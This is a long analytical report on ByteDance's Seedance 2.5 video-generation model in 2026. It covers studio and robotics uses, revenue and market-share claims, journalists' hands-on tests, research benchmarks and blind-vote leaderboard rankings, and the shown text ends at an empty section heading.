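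Xiao Yu's team mixes models, using Seedance 2.5 for shots that have to impress, such as a character's first close-up or a large crowd scene, and version 2.0 or something even cheaper for the rest. The best shots go into the samples used to win contracts, so a client may judge the whole series by a model that made only a small part of it. The company watches its staff's output closely and dismissed nearly ten people in one week while hiring others.

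Cao Yun's company planned a more ambitious project, an animated feature in 4K for cinemas. After half a year it had about 20 minutes and had lowered its target to 1080p. It now gives each employee a fixed computing budget, and those who exceed it or produce nothing usable get worse performance reviews, which makes learning a new model risky. Cao says that Seedance 2.0 fills in the gaps in a vague prompt, while version 2.5 follows instructions more literally and needs precise descriptions of the camera and light. Her colleagues went back to 2.0 because they knew what to expect from it.

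A better model doesn't guarantee a better series, either. The first season of *被裁掉的女孩* ("The Girl Who Was Laid Off") had more than 300 million views on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Three people made most of the first six episodes on LibTV, a platform that offers several models. The team switched to Seedance 2.5 for the second season, and viewers complained about a weaker plot and a more artificial look. TMTPost blames the pressure to release episodes faster, which left less time for the script and for learning the new tool. That explanation fits the complaints about the plot. The comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, because TMTPost doesn't say which one the team used for the first season.

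Xuanjiu made another hit, *归墟* ("Guixu"), alone after more than ten years in game art and advertising. He told TMTPost that the model determines whether a shot can be made, while the creator determines whether it is worth watching. Both series support the article's argument that experienced people gain most from these tools, but two hits are a small sample, and the article does not cover experienced people whose series failed.

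### Seedance Studio

ByteDance was also testing Seedance Studio, a separate product for this market, in August. It covers video production from planning and generating material to revisions and the finished film, according to TMTPost. Jimeng and Doubao mostly give users one clip at a time.

Such a product could help with Cao's main complaint, that a good-looking shot often does not match the dozens of shots around it. If it stored the approved pictures of each character and added them to every request, users would at least not have to do so by hand. It is unclear whether Seedance Studio does this, since the trial was closed. ByteDance had also not announced a price or release date. The product would still depend on the same models, so a change of workflow can't remove their errors.

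### Diggers, cars and robots

On launch day ByteDance named five companies that use Seedance outside the film industry. 张 describes what most of them do with it:

| Company | Business | Use of Seedance |
|---|---|---|
| XCMG (徐工集团) | Construction machinery | Videos that teach workers how to operate machines and carry out each step of a job |
| XPeng (小鹏汽车) | Electric cars | Pictures of product ideas, within the company's own AI design platform |
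| Qiongche (穹彻智能) | Software for robots | Extra training data, adapted to different robot bodies |
| Weifen Zhifei (微分智飞) | Flying robots | Training data for avoiding obstacles, finding a way indoors and following targets |
| Lingchu (灵初智能) | Robots | Still exploring possible uses |

XCMG has the simplest case for using Seedance. Training videos are expensive to film or animate in 3D, and they have to be remade when the procedure changes. TMTPost explains that with Seedance, the company can rewrite the prompt and generate a new version. But mistakes matter more than in a drama, because a trainee who sees a worker pull the wrong lever may learn to do the same. Someone who knows the machine therefore has to check every video. A clay render of the machine would make such mistakes less likely.

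Robots learn tasks such as picking up a cup from thousands of attempts. Doing this with real robots is slow, and crashing real drones is expensive. A video model can produce as many training examples as a company can pay for, including rare ones such as extreme weather. ByteDance suggests the same use for self-driving cars.

A video shows only what an action looks like. When a robot hand lifts a cup, the clip does not contain the angle of each joint or the force of the grip, so the company has to estimate them. If the model makes the cup slide in a way real cups don't, the robot will learn from a false example. TMTPost cites an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who classes video generators as renderers. Their output is meant to look right and does not have to be physically accurate, which makes them a poor basis for training a robot. ByteDance admits that Seedance 2.5 still gets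 the physics of complicated movements wrong.

TMTPost nevertheless writes that robots trained on such clips adapt better to the real world because they have already seen extreme situations, but it gives no test results. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same robot software, one with Seedance clips and one without, and compare how often each succeeds at real tasks. Neither ByteDance nor its customers published such a test at launch.

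The list is evidence of interest but not of results, because it contains no figures for money saved, videos made or accidents avoided. Some of the work must also have begun with earlier versions. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, said in June that robotics companies were already using Seedance to produce data, according to a headline listed by 第一财经's *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务* (2026).

ByteDance's own education app, Doubao Learning, uses Seedance 2.5 to illustrate lessons. In one example, children run through a Southern Song dynasty street, chanting a line by the poet Xin Qiji, until the poet himself appears. ByteDance has not reported whether pupils learn more from such clips.

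### Revenue and market share

Orient Securities, a Chinese broker, put Seedance 2.0's May 2026 revenue at more than 1 billion yuan, as DoNews's *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026) reported on 7 July. Others said that ByteDance kept 70% of this as gross profit.

Tan had already rejected such claims in June. According to TMTPost, he told journalists that every revenue figure in circulation was too high, and joked that the finance department kept asking him whether he was hiding money. He knows the real number, and companies rarely have a reason to understate a popular product's success. But he gave no figure, and ByteDance might want customers and competitors to think its margins are low.

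It is also unclear whether Seedance makes a profit. TMTPost reports that Tan called its prices low, and the article suggests that ByteDance loses more money as more people use it. The article's figures may be unreliable, since it lists the price of Seedance 2.0 Mini as 0.016 yuan per second, less than a tenth of the discounted price in August. ByteDance may have set a higher price for version 2.5 to avoid losing money, or because the new model needs more computation.

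The claim about market share is even weaker. DoNews cites the Chinese outlet AI普瑞斯, which gives Seedance more than 80% of the market by daily consumption and Kling about 14%. DoNews does not explain whether "consumption" means money, tokens or clips, or whether the market is China or the world. The 80% can hardly be a share of worldwide revenue. Orient Securities' figure, which Tan considers too high, amounts to about $1.7 billion a year, or 22% of the $7.7 billion that another broker, GF Securities, forecasts for the whole industry in 2026. An 80% share is more believable for a narrower group, such as Chinese short-drama companies that buy access through platforms like LibTV.

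## August to November 2026: what hands-on tests found

At launch, ByteDance said that Seedance 2.5 still had to improve at the physics of complicated movement and at keeping scenes stable when several subjects interact. Winding spaghetti round a fork is an example of complicated movement, because many soft strands bend and touch at once. In scenes with several subjects, the model has to keep track of who is who and who is holding what.

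Journalists, a reseller and two teams of researchers tested the model over the next four months. They soon ran into the first weakness. The second affected objects more than people, whose faces mostly stayed the same.

### A farewell, a duel and a glass of orange juice

AIX Finance published its test on 2 August. It ran six tasks in Jimeng and did not test a rival model. Most tasks took one or two attempts.

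The first task was a 30-second farewell at a railway station, with one person holding back their sadness. This is hard because the story depends on small changes in a face. The skin looked less waxy than in Seedance 2.0, the acting was less exaggerated, and the face, light and mood stayed consistent for the full 30 seconds. In the second task, a swordsman in red fought a man in black. Their faces, clothes and weapons stayed the same across several cuts, and the fight ran smoothly. This result is encouraging for scenes with several subjects, although two people in different colours are an easy case.

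Extending the duel by ten seconds worked less well. The original clip ended with the men back to back. In the extension, they still looked the same, but they stood still for too long and then started a new fight without any build-up. ByteDance had said that extensions keep their pacing, but this one did not.

A drink advertisement made from 30 images, a video and a soundtrack matched the style of the images, but the people in it picked lemons and the finished product was orange juice. In another clip, an industrial robot arm moved properly, but the clip opened with a close-up of a pen that the prompt had not mentioned. An edit turned the pen into a phone and left the rest unchanged.

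Jimeng's moderation system at first rejected the prompts for the farewell and the duel, although neither seemed sensitive, and AIX Finance had to cut or reword them. It also found that long prompts took more time and triggered the filter more often, which is a drawback for a model that offers such detailed control.

GeekPark's *Seedance 2.5 实测* (2026), from the same day, was more positive. Its main test was a 30-second scene in a café, where a journalist stares at a blank page, starts typing, speeds up and finally closes the laptop with a smile. Outside, the light changes from yellow to deep blue. The reviewer thought the emotion built well over the whole clip. Seedance 2.5 also copied a chemical equation from a screenshot into a teaching video without garbling it.

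### Good camera moves, misplaced cuts

MiniMax released its H3 model on the same day as Seedance 2.5. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) tested both models on the same three tasks. The reviewer used Seedance through Xiaoyunque, a ByteDance app in which an AI agent handles the request, so some mistakes may have come from the agent.

In the first task, a fox walks through a museum at night and meets a Tyrannosaurus skeleton coming to life. The prompt called for five elaborate camera moves in one continuous 15-second shot. H3 kept the museum stable and made a single shot, but left out the opening dive through a whale skeleton, and its fox never really ran. Seedance carried out most of the camera moves but cut between them. The shots did not seem to come from the same museum, the columns vanished at the end, and several skeletons turned into living animals.

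The second task was an advertisement in which a dancer steps out of the design on a drinks can. H3's version looked more like a real advertisement, but it ended on the wrong can, while Seedance's ended on the right one. Neither model managed the dancer's backward slide.

Both failed the third task, a training video for robots. The prompt described four synchronised views of a robot passing a red cube from one hand to the other, with the timing of each event differing by no more than two frames between views. H3 showed the same view four times. Seedance's views differed, but the robot and its movements barely matched the prompt. This failure is more serious than a missing column, because ByteDance promotes the model as a source of robot training data. Simpler clips from a single camera might still be useful.

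The design platform Kittl, which resells the model, gave Seedance 2.5 its highest score, 4.67 out of 5, for camera control, but reported that when a prompt listed several shots, the model merged some of them. In 虎嗅网's test, the model made several cuts when asked for none. The two tests suggest that Seedance 2.5 is better at moving the camera within a shot than at following instructions about cuts. Kittl has a commercial interest in high scores, so its list of faults is more useful than its overall rating of 4.3. The faults include a chair that disappeared as people walked away from it, and impacts that moved one object but not the identical ones beside it.

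For its 20 August article, TMTPost interviewed practitioners who had used the model at work rather than in a test, so there are no shared prompts or counts of attempts. Short-drama producers found it slow and expensive, while some traditional film-makers saw a big advance in the control of light and space. Cao Yun said her colleagues went back to version 2.0 because 2.5 needs precise prompts. Kittl's results support that explanation. Very short prompts were the least predictable, and the model filled the gaps with people, text and effects that nobody had requested.

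How much a fault matters also depends on the film. TMTPost points out that short dramas can hide small flaws with quick cuts, while cinema audiences have time to notice that a coat or a room has changed. Cao's team repairs such changes with 3D modelling and manual work.

### Jimeng blocks a happy ending

On 30 September, 雷峰网's *实测 Seedance 2.5 vs 可灵 3.0，谁能让我们无痛当上视频导演？* compared Seedance 2.5 with Kling 3.0 on two 15-second tasks. Kling 3.0 was already out of date because its successor had entered beta testing two days earlier.

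The first task was a short explainer about OpenClaw 2.0, a workbench for AI agents, presented by a cartoon crayfish. Seedance's clip was quicker to make than Kling's and looked like a polished advertisement. The crayfish stayed the same, but the icons around it were so generic that viewers would not learn what the product does. Kling put the product's name on screen at once and followed the storyboard more closely, but it misspelt "Skill" and its final shot was scattered.

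Small text was also unreliable in Seedance's clip, which seems to contradict GeekPark's success with the equation. GeekPark may have succeeded because it supplied the text, whereas here the model had to make up the labels on a screen. Kittl likewise found that lettering from the prompt stayed legible, but that the model sometimes added a slogan that wasn't in the prompt.

For the second task, 雷峰网 uploaded a still from a television drama in which two lovers die in the snow, and asked for a happy ending. Jimeng rejected the image because the people resembled public figures. The reviewer tried again with text alone, but Jimeng stopped the request because the generated video contained protected material. Kling produced the whole scene, including a rescue and a sunset.

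This shows that ByteDance's filters check both the uploaded file and the finished clip. 雷峰网 argues that a refusal can save a company from paying for a video it can't legally publish. That is true for a studio without the rights, but the two rejections at AIX Finance show that refusals also hinder other users.

### Seven tasks in November

DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, from 15 November, is the broadest comparison by journalists. It tested Seedance 2.5 against Wan 3.0, Kling 4.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview. Kling 4.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview were newer than Seedance, with test versions dating from 28 September and 8 October, according to TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. DoNews describes one clip per model for each task and does not say how many attempts it made.

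The comparison began with a fight between two women in an office. The prompt specified eight quick punches, a slow-motion slap that sends a pair of glasses flying, and a final blow that knocks one woman over a desk. Seedance made the slap convincing, with the cheek deforming under the hand. The other models got the glasses wrong. In Vidu's clip the glasses grew an extra arm, and in Kling's the white lenses broke into black pieces. Wan turned the slap into a punch.

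The next test was of facial acting. A man in tears sees that he has won the lottery, laughs, notices that the ticket has expired and ends with a bitter smile. Seedance did best because it controlled the small muscles around the mouth well. Kling distorted the face during the laughter, and Wan's final smile looked resigned rather than bitter. Vidu's actor started trembling too early but had a good vacant look at the end.

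The multi-reference scene was a dispute at a fruit stall, with separate images of three men, a set of scales, a magnet and a watermelon, plus a voice recording. Seedance lost one man's electric scooter and made the horseshoe magnet round. Kling changed the colour of the scales and the number on them. DoNews preferred Wan, which reproduced the parasol, the scales and the magnet, though the inside of its melon changed from white to red. Vidu got only the parasol wrong, so another reviewer might have ranked Vidu first.

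The fourth task was a dance-off between characters modelled on Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, the heads of Nvidia and AMD, with nine moves in a fixed order. Seedance and Wan showed essentially all nine, and Seedance's dancing was smoother. Kling left one out. Vidu fitted all nine into its 16-second limit but garbled a sign. The published part of the prompt describes the dancers by their hair and clothes rather than by name, which may be why the filters let it through.

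No model showed spaghetti being wound properly. The prompt described a woman turning her fork until the strands wrapped round it, eating them and drinking some orange juice. In the Seedance and Wan clips, the fork turned in spaghetti that was already bundled. Vidu's clip skipped from loose strands on the plate to wound ones a moment later. Kling's also skipped the winding, but its movements looked natural. The prompt specified that the juice should fall from three-quarters of the glass to less than half, but DoNews does not report whether it did.

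A Newton's cradle, five steel balls hanging in a row, has a clearer right answer. When one ball hits the others at speed v, one ball should leave the far end at speed v. Two balls leaving at v/2 would have the same total momentum, but only half the energy:

2 × ½m(v/2)² = ¼mv², compared with ½mv² before the collision

Kling did best, with correct collisions at a realistic speed. Seedance got the collisions broadly right, but its balls moved too slowly. Vidu's balls overlapped and flew about after five seconds, and Wan's were wrong from the start. A pendulum's period depends almost entirely on its length L:

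T = 2π√(L/g)

With 15-centimetre strings, one full swing takes about 0.8 seconds. A reviewer could check the speed by timing a swing with a stopwatch and estimating the string length, but DoNews judged it by eye.

In the last task, a man in a dark room moves a lighter across his face, holds it under his chin and blows it out. The shadows have to move the opposite way from the flame. Seedance handled this best, including the change to light from below. In Kling's clip, the light on the face changed about a second after the lighter moved.

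### How much one clip can prove

If one model succeeds at a task 70% of the time and another 50%, and each makes one clip, there is a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) that only the better model succeeds and a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that only the weaker one does. Over seven such tasks, the weaker model would win about one by luck. Seedance's win in the dance or Kling's with the cradle could easily be due to this kind of luck.

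*CaliBench* (2026) measured how much results vary between attempts by generating 32 clips of each scene with Seedance 2.0. For a pendulum, only two clips were valid at 480p and three at 720p, so a single attempt would very likely have failed. For a ball reaching a fork, all 32 were valid at 480p. Rolling dice also gave 32 valid clips, but the results were much too far from the expected distribution to be chance, a fault that no single clip could reveal.

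Readers can't repeat a reviewer's test exactly. *Motion Without State* (2026) found that Seedance ignores the seed, so the same inputs can produce a different video on each run.

The journalists also chose the prompts and knew which model had made each clip. Most of their prompts were for clips of 15 seconds or less, so the tests provide little evidence about 30-second clips, the main reason to buy Seedance 2.5. They are better evidence of faults that several reviewers found independently. The most common fault is that an object vanishes or changes, as happened with the museum's columns, the scooter, the magnet, Kittl's chair and the lemons.

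### Hundreds of clips with reference files

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVBench*, ran a much larger test of reference-to-video, with 813 cases. An AI model judged each clip against a checklist of what it should copy and what it should change. Other software rated the picture. The scores run to 100:

| Reference | Seedance 2.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object, person or place | 78.88 | 79.00 | MiniMax H3, 78.86 |
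| An action or camera move | 66.10 | 63.05 | HappyHorse-1.0, 68.58 |
| A style | 67.13 | 63.73 | Gemini Omni, 69.24 |
| A clay render, line drawing or rough storyboard | 73.35 | 68.36 | MiniMax H3, 72.94 |
| A storyboard, story or preceding shot | 73.97 | 73.76 | Gemini Omni, 75.11 |
| Several people, objects or places | 77.77 | 76.63 | MiniMax H3, 77.22 |
| Different kinds of reference together | 71.53 | 71.83 | MiniMax H3, 72.36 |
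| Overall | 72.68 | 70.91 | MiniMax H3, 72.41 |

Seedance 2.5 came first overall, but its lead over H3, which anyone can download, was negligible. Its largest gain over version 2.0 was in the group that includes clay renders, as ByteDance's launch claims would suggest. It did not improve at copying a single person or object.

In the storytelling tasks, the score for carrying out the additional instructions fell sharply, from 85.52 with version 2.0 to 72.66 with version 2.5. These tasks include making the next shot after an existing one, which is similar to the task that went wrong when AIX Finance extended its duel. The AI judge's ratings matched people's fairly well but far from perfectly; the rank correlation for following instructions was 0.74.

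Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyGenBench*, concentrated on clay renders. They built 312 cases from 60 scenes and again used an AI judge. It rated how well each model kept the structure of the render, filled in what was missing, and gave the right look or action to the right person. These are the scores for cases without a separate sound file:

| Model | Structure | Missing detail | Right match | Strict score | Passed all 12 structural checks |
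|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.774 | 0.566 | 0.693 | 0.450 | 14.0% |
| Kling 4.0 | 0.746 | 0.591 | 0.652 | 0.425 | 15.0% |
| Wan 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.557 | 0.642 | 0.399 | 16.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.698 | 0.505 | 0.642 | 0.375 | 17.4% |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.639 | 0.539 | 0.667 | 0.344 | 7.2% |

The strict score penalises clips that depart from the render:

strict score = average of the three ratings × (share of the 12 structural checks passed)²

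A clip with an average of 0.7 that passes ten of the 12 checks therefore scores 0.7 × (10/12)² ≈ 0.49. Seedance 2.5 leads on this measure, yet only one in seven of its clips passed every check. Even a model that passed each check 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 12 only 14% of the time (0.85¹² ≈ 0.14). Version 2.0 had a slightly higher share of clips that passed every check, but the difference could be chance. The AI judge disagreed with people on about one structural check in ten, so these shares are rough.

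Tang and colleagues found that a more detailed render is not always better. Going from simple blocks to detailed figures raised Seedance 2.5's structure score by 2.1 points out of 100 but lowered its score for filling in missing detail by 6.0, because the model copied stiff poses and other flaws. So an artist can often stop at a rough version. Matching remained difficult for all five models, and some clips swapped two people's faces but not their clothes.

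Many of the researchers behind both tests work at Tencent. DoNews reports that Tencent became a shareholder in Kling in November, so Tencent had no obvious reason to want Seedance 2.5 to rank first.

### Fewer attempts, dearer failures

GeekPark expected to need two or three attempts to get a usable 30-second clip, compared with more than ten to get a satisfactory result from version 2.0. At Jimeng's full price, one 30-second attempt at 720p cost about 84 yuan. A standard monthly subscription covered fewer than three attempts, or roughly one usable clip.

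Whether the longer clip saves money depends on how many attempts the older model would have taken. At Volcano Engine's prices of about 1 yuan per second for version 2.0 and 1.5 yuan for 2.5, 30 seconds of finished video costs:

- 30a yuan with two 15-second clips from Seedance 2.0, if each takes a attempts
- 45b yuan with one clip from Seedance 2.5, if it takes b attempts

Seedance 2.5 is cheaper per clip than version 2.0 when it needs fewer than two-thirds as many attempts. If 2.0 takes 12 attempts, 2.5 can take up to seven and still cost less. A skilled team that needs only three attempts with 2.0 would need fewer than two with 2.5 to save money. AIX Finance's one or two attempts might meet that threshold, but GeekPark's two or three would not. Neither outlet tested the two versions side by side, and people may remember an older model as worse than it was.

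These calculations leave out the work of joining clips, which 字母AI says can take longer than generating them. They also include a full regeneration for every failure. A missing scooter or a pen in the wrong place may need only an edit, although an edit costs more than a new clip of the same length. An unwanted cut or a badly paced story is harder to repair, and there are more opportunities for both in a longer clip.

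## August to December 2026: blind-vote rankings against rival models

Blind-vote leaderboards placed Seedance 2.5 among the best video models of late 2026, but it had no clear lead over its rivals or even over Seedance 2.0. In late October, it was nearly tied with six other models at the top of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for image-to-video with sound. In mid-November, it was seventh on one of Arena's video leaderboards, one place below Seedance 2.0. These leaderboards average over thousands of votes on good and bad clips, so for the kinds of clip they cover, they rank models more reliably than reviewers who make one clip per model and can easily mistake luck for quality.

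### The main rivals

Alibaba's Wan 3.0, released in August, is the rival closest to Seedance 2.5 in features. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts text, images, audio and video. Build Fast with AI, a site that reviews AI tools, recommends it for long productions that use many reference files.

Kling 4.0, from Kuaishou, also makes 30-second clips. It has stereo sound, 4K resolution and 10-bit colour, and users can set what the picture looks like at chosen moments. DoNews reports that it opened to all users on 15 October. In early November, Kuaishou completed the sale of a stake in Kling for 19.8 billion yuan, so Kling should not lack money for training its next model. The sale valued Kling at about $18 billion, more than Kuaishou's own market value in Hong Kong.

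Google's Gemini Omni Flash has the widest reach. The first version accepted text, images, audio and video and was free in YouTube Shorts, according to RCTV. Version 1.1 came out in August. By October Google had made Omni Flash its default video model, according to the software company Pinggy (2026). Version 1.2 came out on 5 November, when Google also cut the price by 30%.

MiniMax H3 is the strongest model that anyone can download. A company can run it on its own computers and adapt it, which is impossible with Seedance. Two companies seem to have done so already, since Pika offers a model called Pika H3 Flex and Video Rebirth offers one called Hyperflow H3. According to the video service VideoGen, H3 produces video at up to 2K resolution with stereo sound.

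FLUX 3 Max comes from Black Forest Labs, a German company best known for its image generators. It joined the leaders in October at only 720p and $2.55 a minute, compared with about $14 a minute for Seedance 2.5 at the same resolution.

Vidu Q4 Preview, which ShengShu released on 8 October, also competes on price. DoNews gives its lowest price as 0.09 yuan per second, about a seventeenth of what Seedance 2.5 costs at 720p in China, although the cheapest setting may not be comparable.

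| Model | Longest clip | Reference files in one request | Highest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio files | 4K since the autumn |
| Seedance 2.0 | 15 seconds | 9 images, 3 videos, 3 audio files | 4K |
| Wan 3.0 | 30 seconds | Images, videos and audio | At least 1080p |
| Kling 4.0 | 30 seconds | At least 6 images and an audio file | 4K |
| MiniMax H3 | At least 15 seconds | 9 images, 3 videos, 3 audio files | 2K |
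| Vidu Q4 Preview | 16 seconds | At least 6 images and an audio file | – |

The minimum figures for Kling and Vidu come from DoNews' fruit-stall test, which used six numbered images and a voice recording. By November, clip length no longer set Seedance 2.5 apart from its strongest Chinese rivals, but the model still accepts an unusually large number of reference files. DoNews describes 15 reference images as the general standard, half of what Seedance 2.5 accepts.

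### Seven models within 19 points

On Artificial Analysis' image-to-video board with sound, all seven leading models were within 19 points of one another in late October:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1140 | 1124–1156 | 4,209 | 1–6 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1138 | 1123–1153 | 5,054 | 1–6 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1138 | 1121–1155 | 3,688 | 1–7 |
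| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 | 1115–1149 | 3,368 | 1–7 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1127 | 1111–1143 | 5,144 | 1–7 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1125 | 1108–1142 | 3,476 | 1–7 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1121 | 1103–1139 | 2,799 | 2–7 |

Seedance 2.5 had a clear lead over all 16 models below these seven, including some that came out in the same month or later. It scored 110 points above Veo 3.1 and 138 above Kling 3.0, so viewers would be expected to prefer it to Veo about 65% of the time and to Kling about 69%. The leaderboard did not yet include Kling 4.0 or Vidu Q4 Preview.

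Version 2.5 scored 17 points more than version 2.0, which corresponds to a 52 to 48 split. The two scores have margins of 17 and 18 points. If their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

√(17² + 18²) ≈ 25 points

The true gap could therefore be from 8 points in favour of version 2.0 to 42 in favour of version 2.5, which means viewers might choose 2.5 between 49% and 56% of the time. The real range is probably a little narrower, because both scores are measured against Kling 3.0 and share some error. With about twice as many votes for each model, a gap of 17 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

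The previous generation brought a much larger gain. In August, before Artificial Analysis had listed version 2.5, its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* put Seedance 2.0 ahead of Seedance 1.5 pro by 191 points. With that lead, viewers should prefer 2.0 about 75% of the time, while the most favourable estimate for version 2.5 is 56%.

### How Seedance 2.0 went from first to seventh

Seedance 2.0 still led that August board, with 1191 points (±7) from 15,007 votes. MiniMax H3 had 1184 and the first Gemini Omni Flash had 1182. These scores look higher than the October ones only because Artificial Analysis fixed Seedance 1.5 pro at 1000 points in August and later switched to Kling 3.0 as the reference.

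The gaps between models can still be compared. Seedance 2.0 was 119 points above Kling 3.0 in August and 121 above it in October. Its lead over HappyHorse-1.1, a later version of the Alibaba model that did well in the spring, shrank from 85 points to 60, but that change is within the margin of error. Seedance 2.0 fell in the rankings mainly because new models arrived. Five of the six models above it in October were not on the August board, and the sixth, H3, was only seven points behind it in August.

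Sound helped Seedance 2.0 keep its lead that long. On the August leaderboard for video without sound, it had 1337 points to Gemini Omni Flash's 1365, which implies viewers would choose Seedance's clips about 46% of the time. With sound, Seedance was nine points ahead. Its spring comparison with HappyHorse-1.0 had followed the same pattern.

Resolution seems to have mattered little. The October board labels models that ran below 1080p, including two of its top three. Seedance 2.5 has no such label and is listed at its 1080p price, which suggests it ran at 1080p. Viewers may have liked the extra sharpness, but Seedance still only tied with FLUX 3 Max at 720p.

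The scores don't cover Seedance 2.5 4K, which had extra training and could make better clips even at 1080p.

### Arena's voters prefer Google

Arena's rankings changed quickly during the same months. Wan 3.0 debuted in the top three of its video ranking in the week ending 6 September, according to a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). On 5 November, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash topped both of Arena's main video boards, text-to-video and image-to-video, DoNews reports.

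In the week of 9 to 15 November, Seedance 2.0 was sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth, according to IT之家. The site calls this the "AI video" ranking, but Arena has separate boards for text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, so it is unclear which one these places refer to. IT之家 also notes that models count as tied if their scores differ by less than the margin of error. The one-place gap between the two Seedance models is therefore no evidence that version 2.5 is worse, though it makes a large improvement unlikely.

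The image-to-video board of 1 December drew on 2,699,223 votes and ranked 51 models (Arena (2026)). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1510 points, followed by Kling 4.0 with 1498 and a MiniMax model with 1495. Neither Seedance model was in the top three, so both were at least 15 points behind the leader. That gap may still be small, since 15 points means a 52 to 48 split in votes.

Arena also states that MiniMax H3, the best model with downloadable weights, reached 99% of the top score. This percentage is misleading because only differences between Elo scores are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, H3's percentage would rise even though its clips were no better.

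Kling ranked second in the Arena votes, but in DoNews' hands-on test, Kling 4.0 did best at only one of seven tasks, the Newton's cradle. The Arena entry is labelled 3 November, so it may be a newer version than the one DoNews used. DoNews also judged only one clip per task, so the votes are better evidence of how the models compare on short clips.

### Fewer scores for text-to-video

The evidence for text-to-video is thinner. Around September, Build Fast with AI reported that Wan 3.0 led Artificial Analysis' board for text-to-video with sound, at 1242 points. On 12 October, Pinggy wrote that Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 "took the top of the leaderboard" over the summer. Pinggy probably also meant text-to-video, because MiniMax H3 and FLUX 3 Max were ahead of Wan 3.0 on the image-to-video board later that month.

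Artificial Analysis has since replaced the text-to-video test with a new version. In late November, MiniMax H3 scored 1159 points (±13) from 8,225 votes on *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a list limited to downloadable models. That score implies that viewers would prefer it to Kling 3.0, whose score is fixed at 1000, about 71% of the time. Pika H3 Flex scored 1124 points and cost less than half as much per minute.

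The results were similar on the new image-to-video test. H3 scored 1133 points (±15) from 6,258 votes on *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, and Hyperflow H3 scored 1120. H3's score was only seven points below its October score, even though Artificial Analysis had changed the prompts. This suggests that H3's lead over Kling 3.0 doesn't depend much on the choice of prompts.

Text-to-video could be a better test of some of ByteDance's claims, because the model has to generate the face, skin, light and colours itself. In image-to-video, every model starts from the same picture, which already fixes these, so an advantage in generating natural skin is less visible.

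### Did the basic quality improve?

The simplest explanation for the October result is that Seedance 2.5's short clips are only slightly better than its predecessor's. The vote is consistent with anything from no improvement to a modest one.

Some evidence outside the leaderboards supports this explanation. In the large reference-to-video test by Li and colleagues, version 2.5 improved at working from clay renders and similar files but not at copying a single object, person or place. ByteDance may have put most of its effort into length and control rather than the look of an ordinary clip. Root-Nation's *Seedance 2.5 vs Seedance 2.0* (2026) likewise describes the choice between the two versions as a trade-off in clip length, reference control, resolution and cost.

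Alternatively, short clips may have become so good that viewers can hardly tell the best models apart. The October scores also fit this explanation, with seven models from five companies almost level and then a 35-point drop to FLUX 3. If two clips both look convincing, a viewer may choose the one with nicer colours or a more pleasant voice, and the votes will be close to even whatever else the models can do.

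The board can still show progress, however. FLUX 3 Max scored 52 points more than FLUX 3, released three months earlier. The margin of error on that difference is about 22 points, so the gain is almost certainly real. But FLUX 3 started below the leading group, and FLUX 3 Max only caught up with it. It is harder to tell whether a model could break away from the group, since none had done so by October.

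The way people write prompts may explain why version 2.5 was slightly ahead on Artificial Analysis and one place behind on Arena, though both differences are small enough to be chance. Version 2.5 needs more precise prompts than 2.0, according to Cao Yun. Artificial Analysis' staff write detailed prompts and follow the model developers' own advice, while Arena's users type whatever they like, and many of their prompts are probably short.

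### Ten seconds and one picture

Neither leaderboard tests the main new features of version 2.5. The clips last ten seconds or less, and Arena tests Seedance 2.5 at only 720p. Artificial Analysis reduces any video above 1080p to 1080p, so the 4K version would lose three-quarters of its pixels before anyone voted.

Seedance 2.0 can make 15-second clips, so ten seconds is well within its range. Suppose Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 both keep a face steady for the first ten seconds, but a 30-second video from 2.0 changes the face where two clips join. A viewer who sees only the first ten seconds has no reason to prefer either model. The ten-second limit also hides any later differences between 30-second videos from Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Kling 4.0.

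Some of Artificial Analysis' newer prompts do cover related skills. One of its ten categories, "Multi-Scene & Narrative", includes stories with several events and characters who must look the same from shot to shot. Another covers objects that leave the picture and return. Reviewers found faults of this kind in Seedance 2.5, such as the missing scooter and chair. A ten-second story with three shots can show whether a model handles cuts, but not whether it can pace a 30-second scene.

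The blind-vote rankings include almost no reference files, because an image-to-video test supplies only a first frame. Neither organisation's image-to-video board could include the concert with 18 images or the car assembled from a clay render.

Editing has its own boards. Artificial Analysis now uses 217 source clips with sound, 30 of them newly added real footage. The prompts cover 12 kinds of edit, such as replacing an object, changing the background or lighting, redirecting the camera and redubbing speech. ByteDance said it had improved several of these, so comparing versions 2.0 and 2.5 on this board would be more informative than comparing them on the image-to-video board.

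But the editing test leaves out three of the features described earlier:

- Timestamp control. New prompts tie the timing of an edit to something visible, such as a door closing, rather than to a number of seconds.
- Edits based on a reference image. The model receives only a clip and a written instruction, so users can't show it the lamp they want to swap in.
- Extension. Artificial Analysis removed its nine prompts for extending a scene because they ask for new footage rather than a change to the old.

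These boards don't test extension, which was Seedance 2.0's weakest task in ByteDance's own test, so version 2.5 could have improved greatly at it without scoring any higher on them.

Voters also never see refused requests, because they compare two finished clips. Jimeng rejected or blocked several reviewers' prompts, and a high score doesn't help a studio whose scene is refused. Artificial Analysis publishes price and waiting time separately, so buyers have to weigh those against the votes.

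### A 30-second vote

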